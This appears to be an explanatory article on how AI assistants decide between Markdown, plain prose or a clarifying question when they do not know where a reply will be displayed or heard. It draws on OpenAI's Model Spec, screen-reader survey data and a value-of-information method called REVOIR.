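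Conflicting requests are harder to interpret when the user meant the earlier one to restrain the later one. 日本時事新聞 describes a user who asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it immediately and flatly refusing as violations, and wants the model to check whether this is a deliberate exception. Users rarely intend a formatting request to restrain their later requests.

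These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for. The company acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A developer who needs a correction to last should test whether it does.

### Should an assistant infer that a user is blind?

Many blind people don't mention their screen readers, so an assistant that waits to be told will keep giving them instructions that depend on sight, such as to click a green button. It could instead look for signs, such as a question about keyboard shortcuts, a request to describe a photograph or the name of a screen reader. These signs are inconclusive, because many sighted people prefer the keyboard, anyone may want a photograph described, and web developers use screen readers to test their pages.

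An assistant that knows someone uses a screen reader still can't be sure that they are blind. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 83.2% of respondents reported blindness, so assuming blindness would have been wrong for about one in six. Low vision was reported by 18.0%, including some who also reported blindness, and 5.2% used a screen reader for reasons other than a disability.

Blindness also doesn't determine the best format. In the same survey, 6.5% of respondents were both blind and deaf or hard of hearing. Some of them probably read in braille, so an assistant that guessed a user was blind and wrote for the ear could easily choose the wrong format. Many other blind people want structured steps, which is nearly the opposite of what suits a loudspeaker.

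Guessing about a person does more harm than guessing about a screen. If the assistant wrongly concludes that a screen can't display tables, the user gets a slightly awkward answer, but remarking on a disability may offend someone who doesn't have one or expose someone who does. Using a user's clothes on a video call to guess which recipes they would like is a similar mistake, because clothes are weak evidence of what someone likes to eat and the user can tell what the assistant has assumed about their background.

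Personal information can also end up in text meant for other people. OpenAI's new section requires what it calls "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for a private reply may not belong in an email or a shared document. Cornelißen gives OpenAI's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. When she later asks for a draft to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal her pregnancy. Similarly, if the assistant has stored "the user is blind" and mentions it in a cover letter, an employer may learn something the applicant had decided to keep private.

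### The argument over detecting screen readers

In 2014, web developers argued about a related question, whether websites should be able to detect screen readers. An editor's draft at the World Wide Web Consortium proposed a way to do it. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results* (2014) asked users how comfortable they would be with websites detecting their screen readers, first in general and then if it gave them a more accessible experience. The survey had 1,465 respondents, 95% of whom used a screen reader because of a disability.

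| Response | Detection in general | Detection that improves access |
|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Not very comfortable | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Not at all comfortable | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Don't know | 4.8% | 2.2% |

Overall, 78.4% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with detection of their assistive technology, and 86.5% were if it improved access. WebAIM concluded that the vast majority of users were willing to reveal their assistive technology, though fears about privacy and discrimination had long caused resistance to the idea. Among respondents with disabilities, 55.4% were very comfortable with detection in general, compared with 31.4% of the others.

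Several accessibility specialists thought the respondents were wrong. In *why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, Zehe called the results "rather shocking" and thought they should have been the other way around. Zehe wrote as an experienced user of assistive technology and a representative of a browser maker. The accessibility blog Web Axe objected for both privacy and development reasons. It argued that text-only websites had already failed and that developers would build them again if they could send screen reader users to them.

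Roselli (2014), in *On Screen Reader Detection*, argued that WebAIM had asked the wrong question. Groves, in *"Should we detect screen readers?" is the wrong question*, pointed out that websites had no reliable way to detect a screen reader, because browsers don't include that information when they identify themselves. Groves also noted that good practice had moved from identifying the browser toward *feature detection*, testing whether the browser can do a particular thing.

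WebAIM's survey gives some support both for and against separate text-only or screen reader versions of websites. Among respondents with disabilities, 43% used such versions often or whenever they were available. Among all respondents, 29% seldom or never used them, which WebAIM took as a sign that separate versions are not the best approach.

The survey is fairly good evidence that many screen reader users would trade some privacy for better access, but weaker evidence that they would accept an assistant's guess. In the second question, WebAIM promised an improvement that neither a website nor an assistant can guarantee. WebAIM also acknowledged on its mailing list that it was "perhaps a stretch" to treat the respondents as representative of screen reader users generally. The questions were about websites detecting screen readers, not about assistants that infer a disability and may remember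 it for years. WebAIM didn't ask about detection in its 2026 survey.

Even if the figures still hold, about one person in six is uncomfortable with detection in general, and those people can't easily opt out of a guess they don't know about.

### Adapting the format without naming a trait

Feature detection offers a better model for assistants. A web page doesn't need to identify the browser to find out whether it can play a video. Similarly, an assistant can estimate whether someone can skim, see colors or use a mouse without deciding why. Suppose that a user writes "I'm on NVDA and can't find the export button." The reply could begin in either of these ways:

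```text
Since you're blind, I'll explain this without colors.

Press Tab until you hear "Export, button", then press Enter.
```

The second version works for a blind user, someone with low vision and a sighted developer testing the page, and the first adds nothing any of them needs.

In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The recommended answer avoids spoiling the story, because the user might be a parent listening with a child. It also doesn't mention a child, so it won't puzzle an adult who is alone.

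This approach applies to traits the assistant has only inferred. People who say they are blind usually want the assistant to use that information. The man who asked for an omelette recipe "from a blindness perspective" needed more than different formatting.

When an assistant adapts quietly, users can't correct a guess they haven't noticed. In Mowshowitz's summary of the new rules, a model should work context into its answers silently or naturally when it can. But OpenAI also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and that models should answer questions about their use of context fully and accurately, as Cornelißen reports. A developer who mentions testing a page with the NVDA screen reader might get a list where a table would have been better, and may well ask why. If the model truthfully answers, "You mentioned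 NVDA, so I used a list," the developer can ask for the table.

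## Choosing a format when the destination stays unknown

Even after weighing every clue, an assistant may see a 30% chance that its Markdown won't be rendered, and it still has to choose a format. Its *default* is the format it uses when neither instructions nor clues settle the choice. AI companies publish some of these defaults, and developers discover others by observing the models.

### OpenAI's default for conversations and programs

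The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included a setting named "interactive" that a developer's software could switch on or off. It was on by default, and the assistant would then use Markdown and a chatty style. If the software switched it off, the assistant would return only what was requested, with minimal formatting. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the draft, also listed support for both "interactive chat and programmatic use" among the default behaviors.

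With a switch, the model doesn't have to guess, but this one combined two facts that can vary separately. A caller on a phone line can answer questions but has no use for Markdown. Neither position of the switch fits that case, so the developer would also have needed a written instruction.

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) no longer had a switch for whether a person or a program would receive the reply. Its only setting capped the reply's length, and the model had to infer the rest from the messages. Under the spec, the model should assume that it is talking with a person unless the developer attaches a JSON schema or writes something like "just the code, with no formatting". In a conversation, it should put code in a code block even if the reply contains nothing else. For a program, it should return exactly what the request specifies, with no text around it.

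In the HTML form example from the previous section, a developer who forgets "with no markdown formatting" and saves the reply straight to a file also saves a greeting and some backticks, though the first test usually reveals the mistake.

A model can also assume that software will use its reply when a person will read it, and this mistake is harder to notice. OpenAI tells the model to take "no markdown formatting" as a sign that software will use the output. But a developer whose customers read replies as text messages might write the same words. Markdown wouldn't display properly in those messages, but the customers may well want an explanation, and a model that too readily assumes the output is for software would leave it out. The developer can prevent this by adding that a person will read the reply.

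Under a separate guideline in the 2025 document, the assistant writes in Markdown, with LaTeX for formulas, unless somebody specifies otherwise. It names the programming language at the start of each code block and puts a backslash before any character that should appear literally, such as a backtick. These details help only where software renders the formatting, since a plain terminal displays the backslash along with the rest of the text.

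OpenAI's guidance on voice covers structure as well as length. If someone planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider, the recommended spoken reply mentions the venue, guest list, food and decorations, then offers a detailed list. OpenAI faults a reply that recites seven labeled items. But when someone asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, the recommended reply runs to several paragraphs, and OpenAI faults a four-sentence summary for ignoring the request for detail. The longer reply has no headings or lists. It explains the causes one at a time and says how each led to the next, so a listener can follow it. A developer who only tells the model to "keep it short" will get poor answers to requests for detail.

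Sometimes the best answer doesn't fit the format a developer or user demanded. OpenAI wants the assistant to give the best answer that does fit, and to break the format only if it has to refuse and the format has no way to express a refusal. For example, a user might demand a YES or NO on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either word could reveal something about the number, so the assistant should decline in a sentence. A person can read that sentence, but a program that accepts only YES or NO will fail on it. A developer can prevent the failure by allowing a third value, such as DECLINED.

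### What the 2026 revision changed

OpenAI may well have kept its rule on conversations and programs in some form when it dropped the headings on Markdown and voice in October 2026. The 2025 document put that rule in the chapter on doing good work, separate from the chapter on style, and applied it to questions and comments as well as formatting. Constantin reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and Mowshowitz found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. These descriptions are too general to confirm that the rule survived.

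Developers can avoid relying on an assistant's default formatting by specifying the format themselves. Mowshowitz reports that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged and that guidelines are still weak defaults, so in both versions an explicit instruction to return bare JSON, or a schema that enforces it, outranks any formatting default.

A change to the Model Spec also doesn't immediately change the models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to describe model behavior up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind it. Some of what OpenAI wrote in October may not appear in its models until early 2027.

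Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models followed an earlier version of the Model Spec. They wrote 596 test prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 percentage points, in the chapter that contained the rule on conversations and programs. This suggests that the newer models follow that rule better too, but the evidence is weak because the prompts covered 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts for each on average, and there is no separate score for formatting. Guo and Wolfe also warn against relying on the absolute scores, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

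### Defaults in the API

OpenAI's models have not always followed the Model Spec's Markdown rule for developers. From December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models avoided Markdown in the API unless the developer's instructions began with "Formatting re-enabled". GPT-5, released in August 2025, also left Markdown out by default in the API because some developers' applications couldn't render it. In October 2025, the Model Spec still prescribed Markdown unless somebody specified otherwise.

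Defaulting to plain text can also cause problems for developers who want formatting. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the "Formatting re-enabled" line no longer worked as well as it had. The model's reasoning sometimes included a reminder to use Markdown, but the reply still came without it. One suggested fix was to put the formatting preference in a final system or developer message. A single post can't show how common the problem was.

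GPT-6 Astra tends to write lists and tables unless asked for prose, which is roughly the opposite of GPT-5's default. A developer who never mentioned formatting could therefore have received plain text from GPT-5 and tables from its successor with the same prompt.

Defaults can also change without a new generation of models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, includes a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made "overly long or bullet-heavy responses" less common in both ChatGPT and the API. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies in ChatGPT more concise for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans, but didn't change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. The same question in ChatGPT may therefore get a longer answer on a Plus account than on a free one.

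These differences don't necessarily contradict the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the document describes the model, not the whole product, and the company can add system messages, hidden from developers, to API requests. Developers therefore can't tell whether a change in formatting came from the model or from one of these messages. In either case, they can correct it by stating the format they want in the prompt.

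### Anthropic and Google

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what situation it is probably in and whom it is probably talking to. For instance, a request with no system prompt has probably come through the API, so Claude should act as a good general collaborator for the people who use the API. Anthropic also wants Claude's replies to meet unstated standards, which presumably include a format that the reader can use.

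This approach handles unusual cases well, but it doesn't give developers a specific format to expect. An assistant that knows a request came through the API also can't tell from that alone whether anything will render the reply.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the late 2025 versions, it told Claude to use the minimum formatting needed for clarity and to answer casual questions in sentences instead of lists. These prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer who likes the app's restrained style may get a different style in a product built with the API.

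Anthropic's prompting guide recommends that developers describe the format they want instead of banning the one they don't, and explain why. In one of its examples, an instruction never to use ellipses works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the reply and can't pronounce them. The guide also says that a prompt's style can affect the reply's style, so removing Markdown from the prompt may reduce it in the reply. Developers who use Markdown headings to organize instructions for a phone line can therefore encourage the model to write Markdown, even though they know nothing will render it.

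Google's more basic advice for its Gemini API is that developers can name the format they want, such as a table, a bulleted list or a paragraph.

### Fixed rules or judgment

One reason OpenAI gives for writing down rules that a capable model might work out for itself is to make up for a model's lack of intelligence. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their work on difficult calculations before giving the answer, but newer models learned to do this in training. According to Releasebot, an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that couldn't reason before replying.

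Other rules make up for a lack of information. OpenAI says an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or which safeguards exist outside the model. It argues that a specific rule makes behavior more predictable in these cases, even if a model could find the right answer with enough research and thought.

Choosing a format for an unknown destination is hard mostly because information is missing. A more capable model makes better use of clues, but when a request contains none, it is no better than a weaker model at guessing whether the answer will be played through a loudspeaker. The October 2026 revision leaves style more to users' preferences, which works for someone with a long history in ChatGPT, but a request from a new developer's script may come with no history. The case for retiring detailed rules is therefore weaker for formatting than for traits like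 humor or warmth, which a model can usually judge from the conversation.

Letting a model choose the format also makes testing harder. Suppose it puts a table in one reply out of ten. A developer who checks five replies has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing no table, and may then connect the model to a phone line, believing it writes only prose. If the model followed a fixed default, its first reply would better predict the rest.

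But a rule that allows no exceptions would be worse than either, because an assistant following it would keep sending tables to a user who had just complained about hearing asterisks. OpenAI lets context override its style guidelines, while a default such as truthfulness changes only if somebody explicitly asks. Formatting belongs with style because the assistant often has only clues to go on, and a wrong guess usually does little harm.

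It is probably most practical to give each product a stable default format, which the model departs from when the evidence is strong enough. The company or developer that controls the display is best placed to choose that default. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly switching formats and from wrongly keeping the default.

### Working out when to drop Markdown

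The *expected loss* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that an answer in Markdown loses 10 points if the marks appear raw, plain prose loses 2 points if Markdown would have rendered, and the right format loses none. These invented numbers stand for the user's lost time and annoyance.

At the 30% chance of no rendering that followed from a dictated message in the previous section, the two choices compare like this:

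```text
Markdown:     0.30 × 10  =  3.0
Plain prose:  0.70 × 2   =  1.4
```

Prose is the better choice, even though Markdown would probably have rendered. At a 10% chance, Markdown has an expected loss of 1.0 and prose 1.8, so Markdown is better. If *p* is the chance of no rendering, the two are equal when

10*p* = 2(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 2/12, or one in six. Above that, the assistant should write prose. In general, the choice flips at the cost of unnecessary prose divided by the sum of the two costs. Only their ratio matters, so costs of 50 and 10 would give the same result.

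A clue should change the format only if it moves the estimate across the flip point. The dictated message did so by raising the estimate from 10% to 30%. In a company's own chat app, the same message raised it only from 1% to about 4%, so the assistant should keep using Markdown.

The same reasoning can justify different defaults for different products. OpenAI controls ChatGPT's window and can make sure it renders Markdown, so the chance of a user seeing unrendered Markdown there is close to zero. Leaving Markdown out of GPT-5's API replies would have been sensible if at least one in six went somewhere that couldn't render it. OpenAI hasn't published that share, and it may well have changed since.

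The harm done by choosing the wrong format depends on the answer. If the user needs to compare ten products by five features, losing the table might do 8 points of harm instead of 2, and the better choice then changes at 8/18, or 44%. For "Paris is the capital of France", neither mistake does any harm, so the calculation is unnecessary.

These losses also depend on the reader. Someone who uses a screen reader to jump between headings loses more from a long answer in plain paragraphs than a sighted reader who can scan the page. If the loss is 6 points, the better choice changes at 6/16, or 38%. An average loss of 2 points can hide this, because most readers lose only a little.

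"No rendering" also covers several destinations. Raw Markdown might lose 4 points in a terminal, where a patient reader can still use it, and 16 through a loudspeaker. If the two are equally common, the average loss is the 10 used above. A dictated message makes a failure to render more likely, and it also raises the average loss because speech becomes more likely than a terminal. If the assistant could be sure that any failure to render would mean speech, the choice would flip when the probability of failure reached 2/18, or one in nine.

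A program that accepts only JSON rejects both Markdown and prose, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It would matter if the assistant were considering replying in bare JSON, but that is unlikely to be the right format unless a schema or an instruction points to it.

These calculations treat each answer separately, which is right for a single request. In a longer conversation, it also matters whether the user will notice the mistake. A user who hears "asterisk asterisk" can complain, and an assistant that remembers the complaint won't repeat the mistake, but a user who gets a paragraph where a table would have helped may never realize it. Over ten answers, Markdown in the wrong place might therefore lose 10 points in total, while unnecessary prose loses 20. Starting with Markdown would then be the better choice unless the chance of it being wrong exceeded 20/30, or two in three.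 This assumes that the user complains after the first answer, and some people will just stop using the product.

### Rewriting the answer about log files

An assistant that doesn't know where its answer will be used can limit itself to Markdown that is easy to read even when nothing renders it. Under the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model facing an ambiguous question should similarly cover all its bases if it can.

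| Element | What appears without rendering | A safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Hyphens or numbers, as in an ordinary email | None needed in text; a sentence is better for speech |
| Bold warning | Asterisks around the words | A short sentence just before the risky step |
| Heading | Hash signs | None in a short answer; keep real headings in a long one |
| Table | Vertical bars and uneven columns | A list that labels each value, or a sentence that states the result |
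| Link on a word | The word in brackets, then the address | The name of the page, then the full address |
| Code block | Lines of backticks | A line indented by four spaces, after a blank line |
| LaTeX formula | Backslashes and braces | Ordinary characters or words |

Formulas show how little some of these substitutions cost. When a user asks for the derivative of x², OpenAI's example from 2025 includes this line:

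```text
\[ \frac{d}{dx} x^2 = 2x \]
```

"The derivative of x² is 2x" is clear on a screen, in a terminal or through most speech programs. But a page of integrals would be harder to read in plain text than as rendered math.

The answer about log files from the first section had a heading, a bold warning, a table and a fenced command. A version that works in more places could look like this:

````text
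You can clear old logs from the nginx folder, which takes up 4 GB,
and the app folder, which takes up 2 GB, but not from the audit folder.
````

This command deletes compressed nginx logs that are more than 30 days
old. You can't undo it.

    find /var/log/nginx -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -delete
````

In a chat window that renders Markdown, the four spaces turn the command into a code block, which keeps its quotation marks and asterisk intact. In a terminal, the command is on its own line with no backticks to copy by mistake, and the shell ignores the leading spaces. A screen reader user can read the whole answer in order, and it is short enough that the lack of a heading hardly matters.

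A listener now hears an instruction to leave the audit folder alone, instead of having to connect a "no" with a column name. The warning also comes before the command, so someone who stops listening when the punctuation starts has already heard it. But the command is still useless when read aloud, and the speech program may mispronounce "nginx", which people say as "engine x". A program that accepts only JSON still rejects the whole reply.

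The change has drawbacks for someone reading in a chat window. The table let them find any size or permission at a glance, and the bold warning was hard to miss. Some chat windows won't highlight the command's syntax without a language label. The new version also leaves out the size of the audit folder, which matters little to someone who shouldn't clear it but would matter to someone checking where the space had gone.

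Suppose that this version costs 1 point where Markdown would have rendered, and 2 points where it wouldn't, because a listener still has to sit through the command. The expected losses, using the earlier costs for the other two formats, are:

| Chance of no rendering | Full Markdown | Plain prose | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| One in six | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
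| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With these costs, the rewritten answer is the best choice when the probability is between one in nine and one in three. It helps most around one in six, where the other two formats are equally bad. An assistant that is fairly sure of the destination should write for that destination instead.

Sentences stop working when there are more items. With 30 folders, nobody wants to read or hear the sizes in a paragraph, and a list is a better compromise:

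```text
- nginx: 4 GB, safe to clear
- app: 2 GB, safe to clear
- audit: 1 GB, do not clear
```

The hyphens are necessary because Markdown joins neighboring lines into one paragraph unless a blank line or a list mark separates them. Without them, a list that looks tidy in a terminal would run together in many chat windows. At 30 items, this list is still too long for a listener, and the assistant would do better to name the three largest folders and offer to list the rest.

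Some answers also contain text that the user will use elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 guidance favors giving people something they can use immediately, such as a complete email. A user may read the draft in a window that renders Markdown and then paste it into an email program that doesn't, so the customer sees asterisks around the delivery date. The assistant can format its own comments for the chat window, but it should write the email in plain paragraphs unless it knows the email program will keep the formatting.

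## Deciding whether to ask, state an assumption or just answer

So far, the assistant has had to choose a format using only what it already knew. It has more options if a person is there to reply. It can ask a *clarifying question*, which comes before the answer and finds out what the user wants. Or it can give a *stated assumption*, an answer based on a guess, with the guess said openly so that the user can correct it. For the question about log files, the assistant might write either of these lines:

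```text
Are you reading this on a screen or listening to it?

I've left out the table in case you're listening. I can add one.
```

Asking a question delays the answer until the user replies, while a stated assumption comes with the answer and takes a listener about five seconds to hear.

The assistant can also act on an assumption without mentioning it, for example by simply writing in prose. Or it can write an answer that suits several possible settings, like the rewritten log-file answer, which worked fairly well in both a chat window and a terminal.

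Stating an assumption helps most when the user can't tell what the assistant left out, such as a table.

### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask a question when the answer would reduce its expected loss by more than asking would increase it. The *value of information* is how much learning a fact before making a decision reduces the expected loss from that decision.

The previous section used invented losses of 10 points for Markdown that appears raw and 2 for unnecessary prose. With a 30% chance that Markdown won't render, the assistant writes prose and expects to lose 1.4 points. Knowing the destination would save those 1.4 points. In a company's own chat app, where the chance might be 1%, the assistant writes Markdown and expects to lose only 0.1, so the inconvenience of almost any question would outweigh the saving.

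Decision theorists had worked out the value of information by the 1960s. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied decision theory to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, which read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and start filling in the appointment. Horvitz used the costs and benefits of these choices to derive two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

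The same method works for formats. If only people receive the answers and asking a question loses half a point, Markdown is best below a 5% chance of no rendering, because its expected loss there is less than 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. Prose without comment is best above a 75% chance, where its expected loss is less than 2 × 0.25, also 0.5. In between, the assistant should ask.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the details are uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could show the relevant part of the calendar and let the user choose. An assistant that covers several possibilities similarly gives up some precision to avoid a bad guess.

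### OpenAI's rules on asking

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI describes the same trade-off in words, asking the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually attempt the request and mention what information would improve the answer. It should also look for missing facts before asking. For example, a coding agent writing a status message could search the project's code to find out whether the message will be shown on a web page or played through a loudspeaker.

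In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The recommended answer lists colleges in Rochester, New York, then offers to help if the user meant a different Rochester. OpenAI faults a reply that only asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota.

In another example, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. This time OpenAI recommends asking which of three teams the user means, though the example's heading also allows a comprehensive answer. If the assistant remembers that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan, it should give that team's roster without asking. OpenAI faults the same answer when the assistant has no evidence of which team the user means.

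The odds may explain the difference. Suppose 90% of people who ask about Rochester mean the city in New York, while 50% of those who ask about the Giants mean the San Francisco team. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a clarifying question loses half a point, guessing loses an average of 0.3 points for Rochester and 1.5 for the Giants, so asking is worthwhile only for the Giants.

OpenAI's third example is closer to the problem of an unknown destination. A developer asks for some Python code to be translated into JavaScript and wants only valid JavaScript back. The code reads a file, which JavaScript does differently depending on where it runs. OpenAI faults a reply that asks where the code will run. The recommended reply assumes Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and mentions this in a comment on the first line. JavaScript ignores comments, so the developer can read the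 assumption and the code still works. A question would cause a syntax error if a program tried to run it.

JSON doesn't allow comments, but a developer can add an "assumptions" field to the schema, where the model can record a guess without making the JSON invalid.

OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have goals and preferences similar to those of an average, reasonable person. This assumption works for the example of colleges in Rochester, but less well for choosing a format. The average user can see the screen, so an assistant that relies on this rule will keep guessing wrong for the minority who can't.

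The October 2026 revision keeps the general approach. According to Cornelißen, when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz reports that the model should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative.

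Taken literally, the rule on unclear cases would require an assistant to comment every time it guessed at a format. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, because it also wants models to use context silently or naturally when they can, and most formatting mistakes do little harm. Newsroom America notes that the revision adjusted some default behaviors. Cornelißen's summary doesn't mention the Rochester, Giants or code examples. Developers who want a particular policy on asking questions should put it in the system prompt.

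### When a program might receive the question

Asking a question makes sense only if somebody can answer it. Suppose a reply has a 70% chance of going to a chat window that renders Markdown, a 20% chance of being read aloud, and a 10% chance of going to a program that saves whatever text it receives in a customer's record. The chance that Markdown won't be rendered is then 30%.

Answering in prose without stating an assumption loses 2 points in the chat window and nothing elsewhere, since this program accepts plain text. Stating the assumption reduces the loss in the chat window to 1 point, because some users will then ask for the table. It also loses 0.1 points wherever a person is present, because it takes up their attention. If the program receives the statement, the loss is 5 points, because the customer's record then includes a remark about tables.

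A question costs *c* points when a person is present, and then leads to the right format. If the program receives it, it costs 15, because the record contains a question where the answer should be. The expected losses are:

```text
Silent prose:       0.70 × 2                          =  1.40
Stated assumption:  0.70 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 5  =  1.29
Question:           0.90 × c + 0.10 × 15              =  0.9c + 1.50
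```

Asking is the worst of the three options, even if people don't mind being asked and *c* is zero. The 10% chance that a program will read the reply adds 1.5 points to the expected loss by itself, more than the total expected loss from answering in prose without stating an assumption.

If the assistant can rule out the program, the chance of a chat window rises to 78% and the chance of speech to 22%. The expected loss is then 1.56 for silent prose, 0.88 for a stated assumption and *c* for a question. Asking is now the best choice if *c* is below 0.88. An assistant that compared asking only with silent prose would set the limit at 1.56 and ask too often.

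The best choice therefore depends heavily on the chance of a program. This table keeps the same proportion of chat to speech and assumes that a question costs a person half a point:

| Chance of a program | Silent prose | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.56 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 1.70 | 3.40 |

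With these figures, asking is best when the chance that a program will process the answer is below 3.6%, stating an assumption is best between 3.6% and 12%, and answering in prose without stating an assumption is best above 12%.

A developer can remove most of this uncertainty by adding "A person will read or hear every reply" to the system prompt. That sentence reduces the lowest expected loss from 1.29 to 0.50. A separate tool for asking questions also helps, because it keeps the question out of the text the program saves.

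At the same 30% chance of no rendering, the log-file answer rewritten to cover several possibilities had an expected loss of 1.3, almost exactly the same as the answer with a stated assumption. It also adds no remark that a program might save, so it is probably the safer choice when it is hard to estimate the chance that a program will process the answer.

These figures are for a single answer. Over ten similar answers with no program involved, answering in prose without stating an assumption would lose 15.6 points, while one question could settle the format for all ten. A question near the start of a long conversation can be worthwhile even if it loses several points. But a stated assumption may also settle the format if the user corrects it after the first answer.

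### A method that estimates the value of a question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published a method in September called REVOIR, in which a language model makes these estimates for each request. They tested it on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. REVOIR works like this:

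1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. The software converts these scores into weights that add up to 100%.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five meanings. The weighted average of the scores is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each of the five meanings would reply, then revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
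4. The software averages the new scores for each question and subtracts the cost of the extra words.
5. If the best question scores higher than answering now, the assistant asks it and repeats the process with the user's reply. Otherwise it answers.

The penalty in step 4 is based on a word limit that the user can set. In the main tests, there was no penalty for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant and 50 from the user. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, and it equalled the value of a perfect answer when a message was twice its limit.

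If users can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction from the weights, so if the most likely meaning has a weight of 60%, the estimated chance is 40%.

Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, which isn't always the most useful one. An assistant might think someone is equally likely to be using Safari or Chrome. Asking would remove that uncertainty, but both browsers display the same table, so the reply wouldn't help the assistant choose a format, and REVOIR would give the question no value.

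Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared these approaches on 380 test cases, with one AI model playing the user and grading the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary agent that decides for itself when to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 |
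| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reducing uncertainty, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Shown the right answer and told to rephrase it | 0 | 0.619 |

With the smallest budget, REVOIR was about as accurate as the ordinary agent and asked half as many questions. However, the imagined replies meant that it processed about four times as much text. That could cause a noticeable delay, which the word budget doesn't include. With two more capable models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 mini, REVOIR was also more accurate than the ordinary agent.

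REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct the answer. With the smallest budget, the average fell from 1.9 questions to 1.0, while users made 1.25 corrections and correctness rose to 0.564. The total number of questions and corrections fell with the larger budgets but rose slightly with the smallest, from 1.9 to 2.2, although the paper reports that REVOIR needed less clarification overall when users could make corrections.

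This result supports answering first when the answer is easy to correct. It applies better when Markdown symbols are read aloud than when a table is left out, because the reader may not notice that the table is missing.

In a second test, REVOIR planned breakfasts for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given example profiles of other people, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences with about two questions. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% with nearly ten questions, and one that always asked satisfied about 51% with 22.

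The example profiles explain part of this advantage. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences when it estimated each one separately, roughly the same as always asking. When it compared whole sets of preferences instead, it satisfied only about 35%, no better than an ordinary agent. Assistants may likewise infer destinations better if they estimate separate probabilities for whether the answer will be rendered, whether someone will hear it and whether anyone can reply.

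The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read some of the conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The nine agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that it rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than REVOIR's results suggest, either because the answer is good enough or because they can't be bothered.

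People also ignore questions. When the simulated user dismissed one question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested in conversations that ended with the assistant's answer. This is encouraging, but a real customer might leave the conversation, which the simulated user didn't do.

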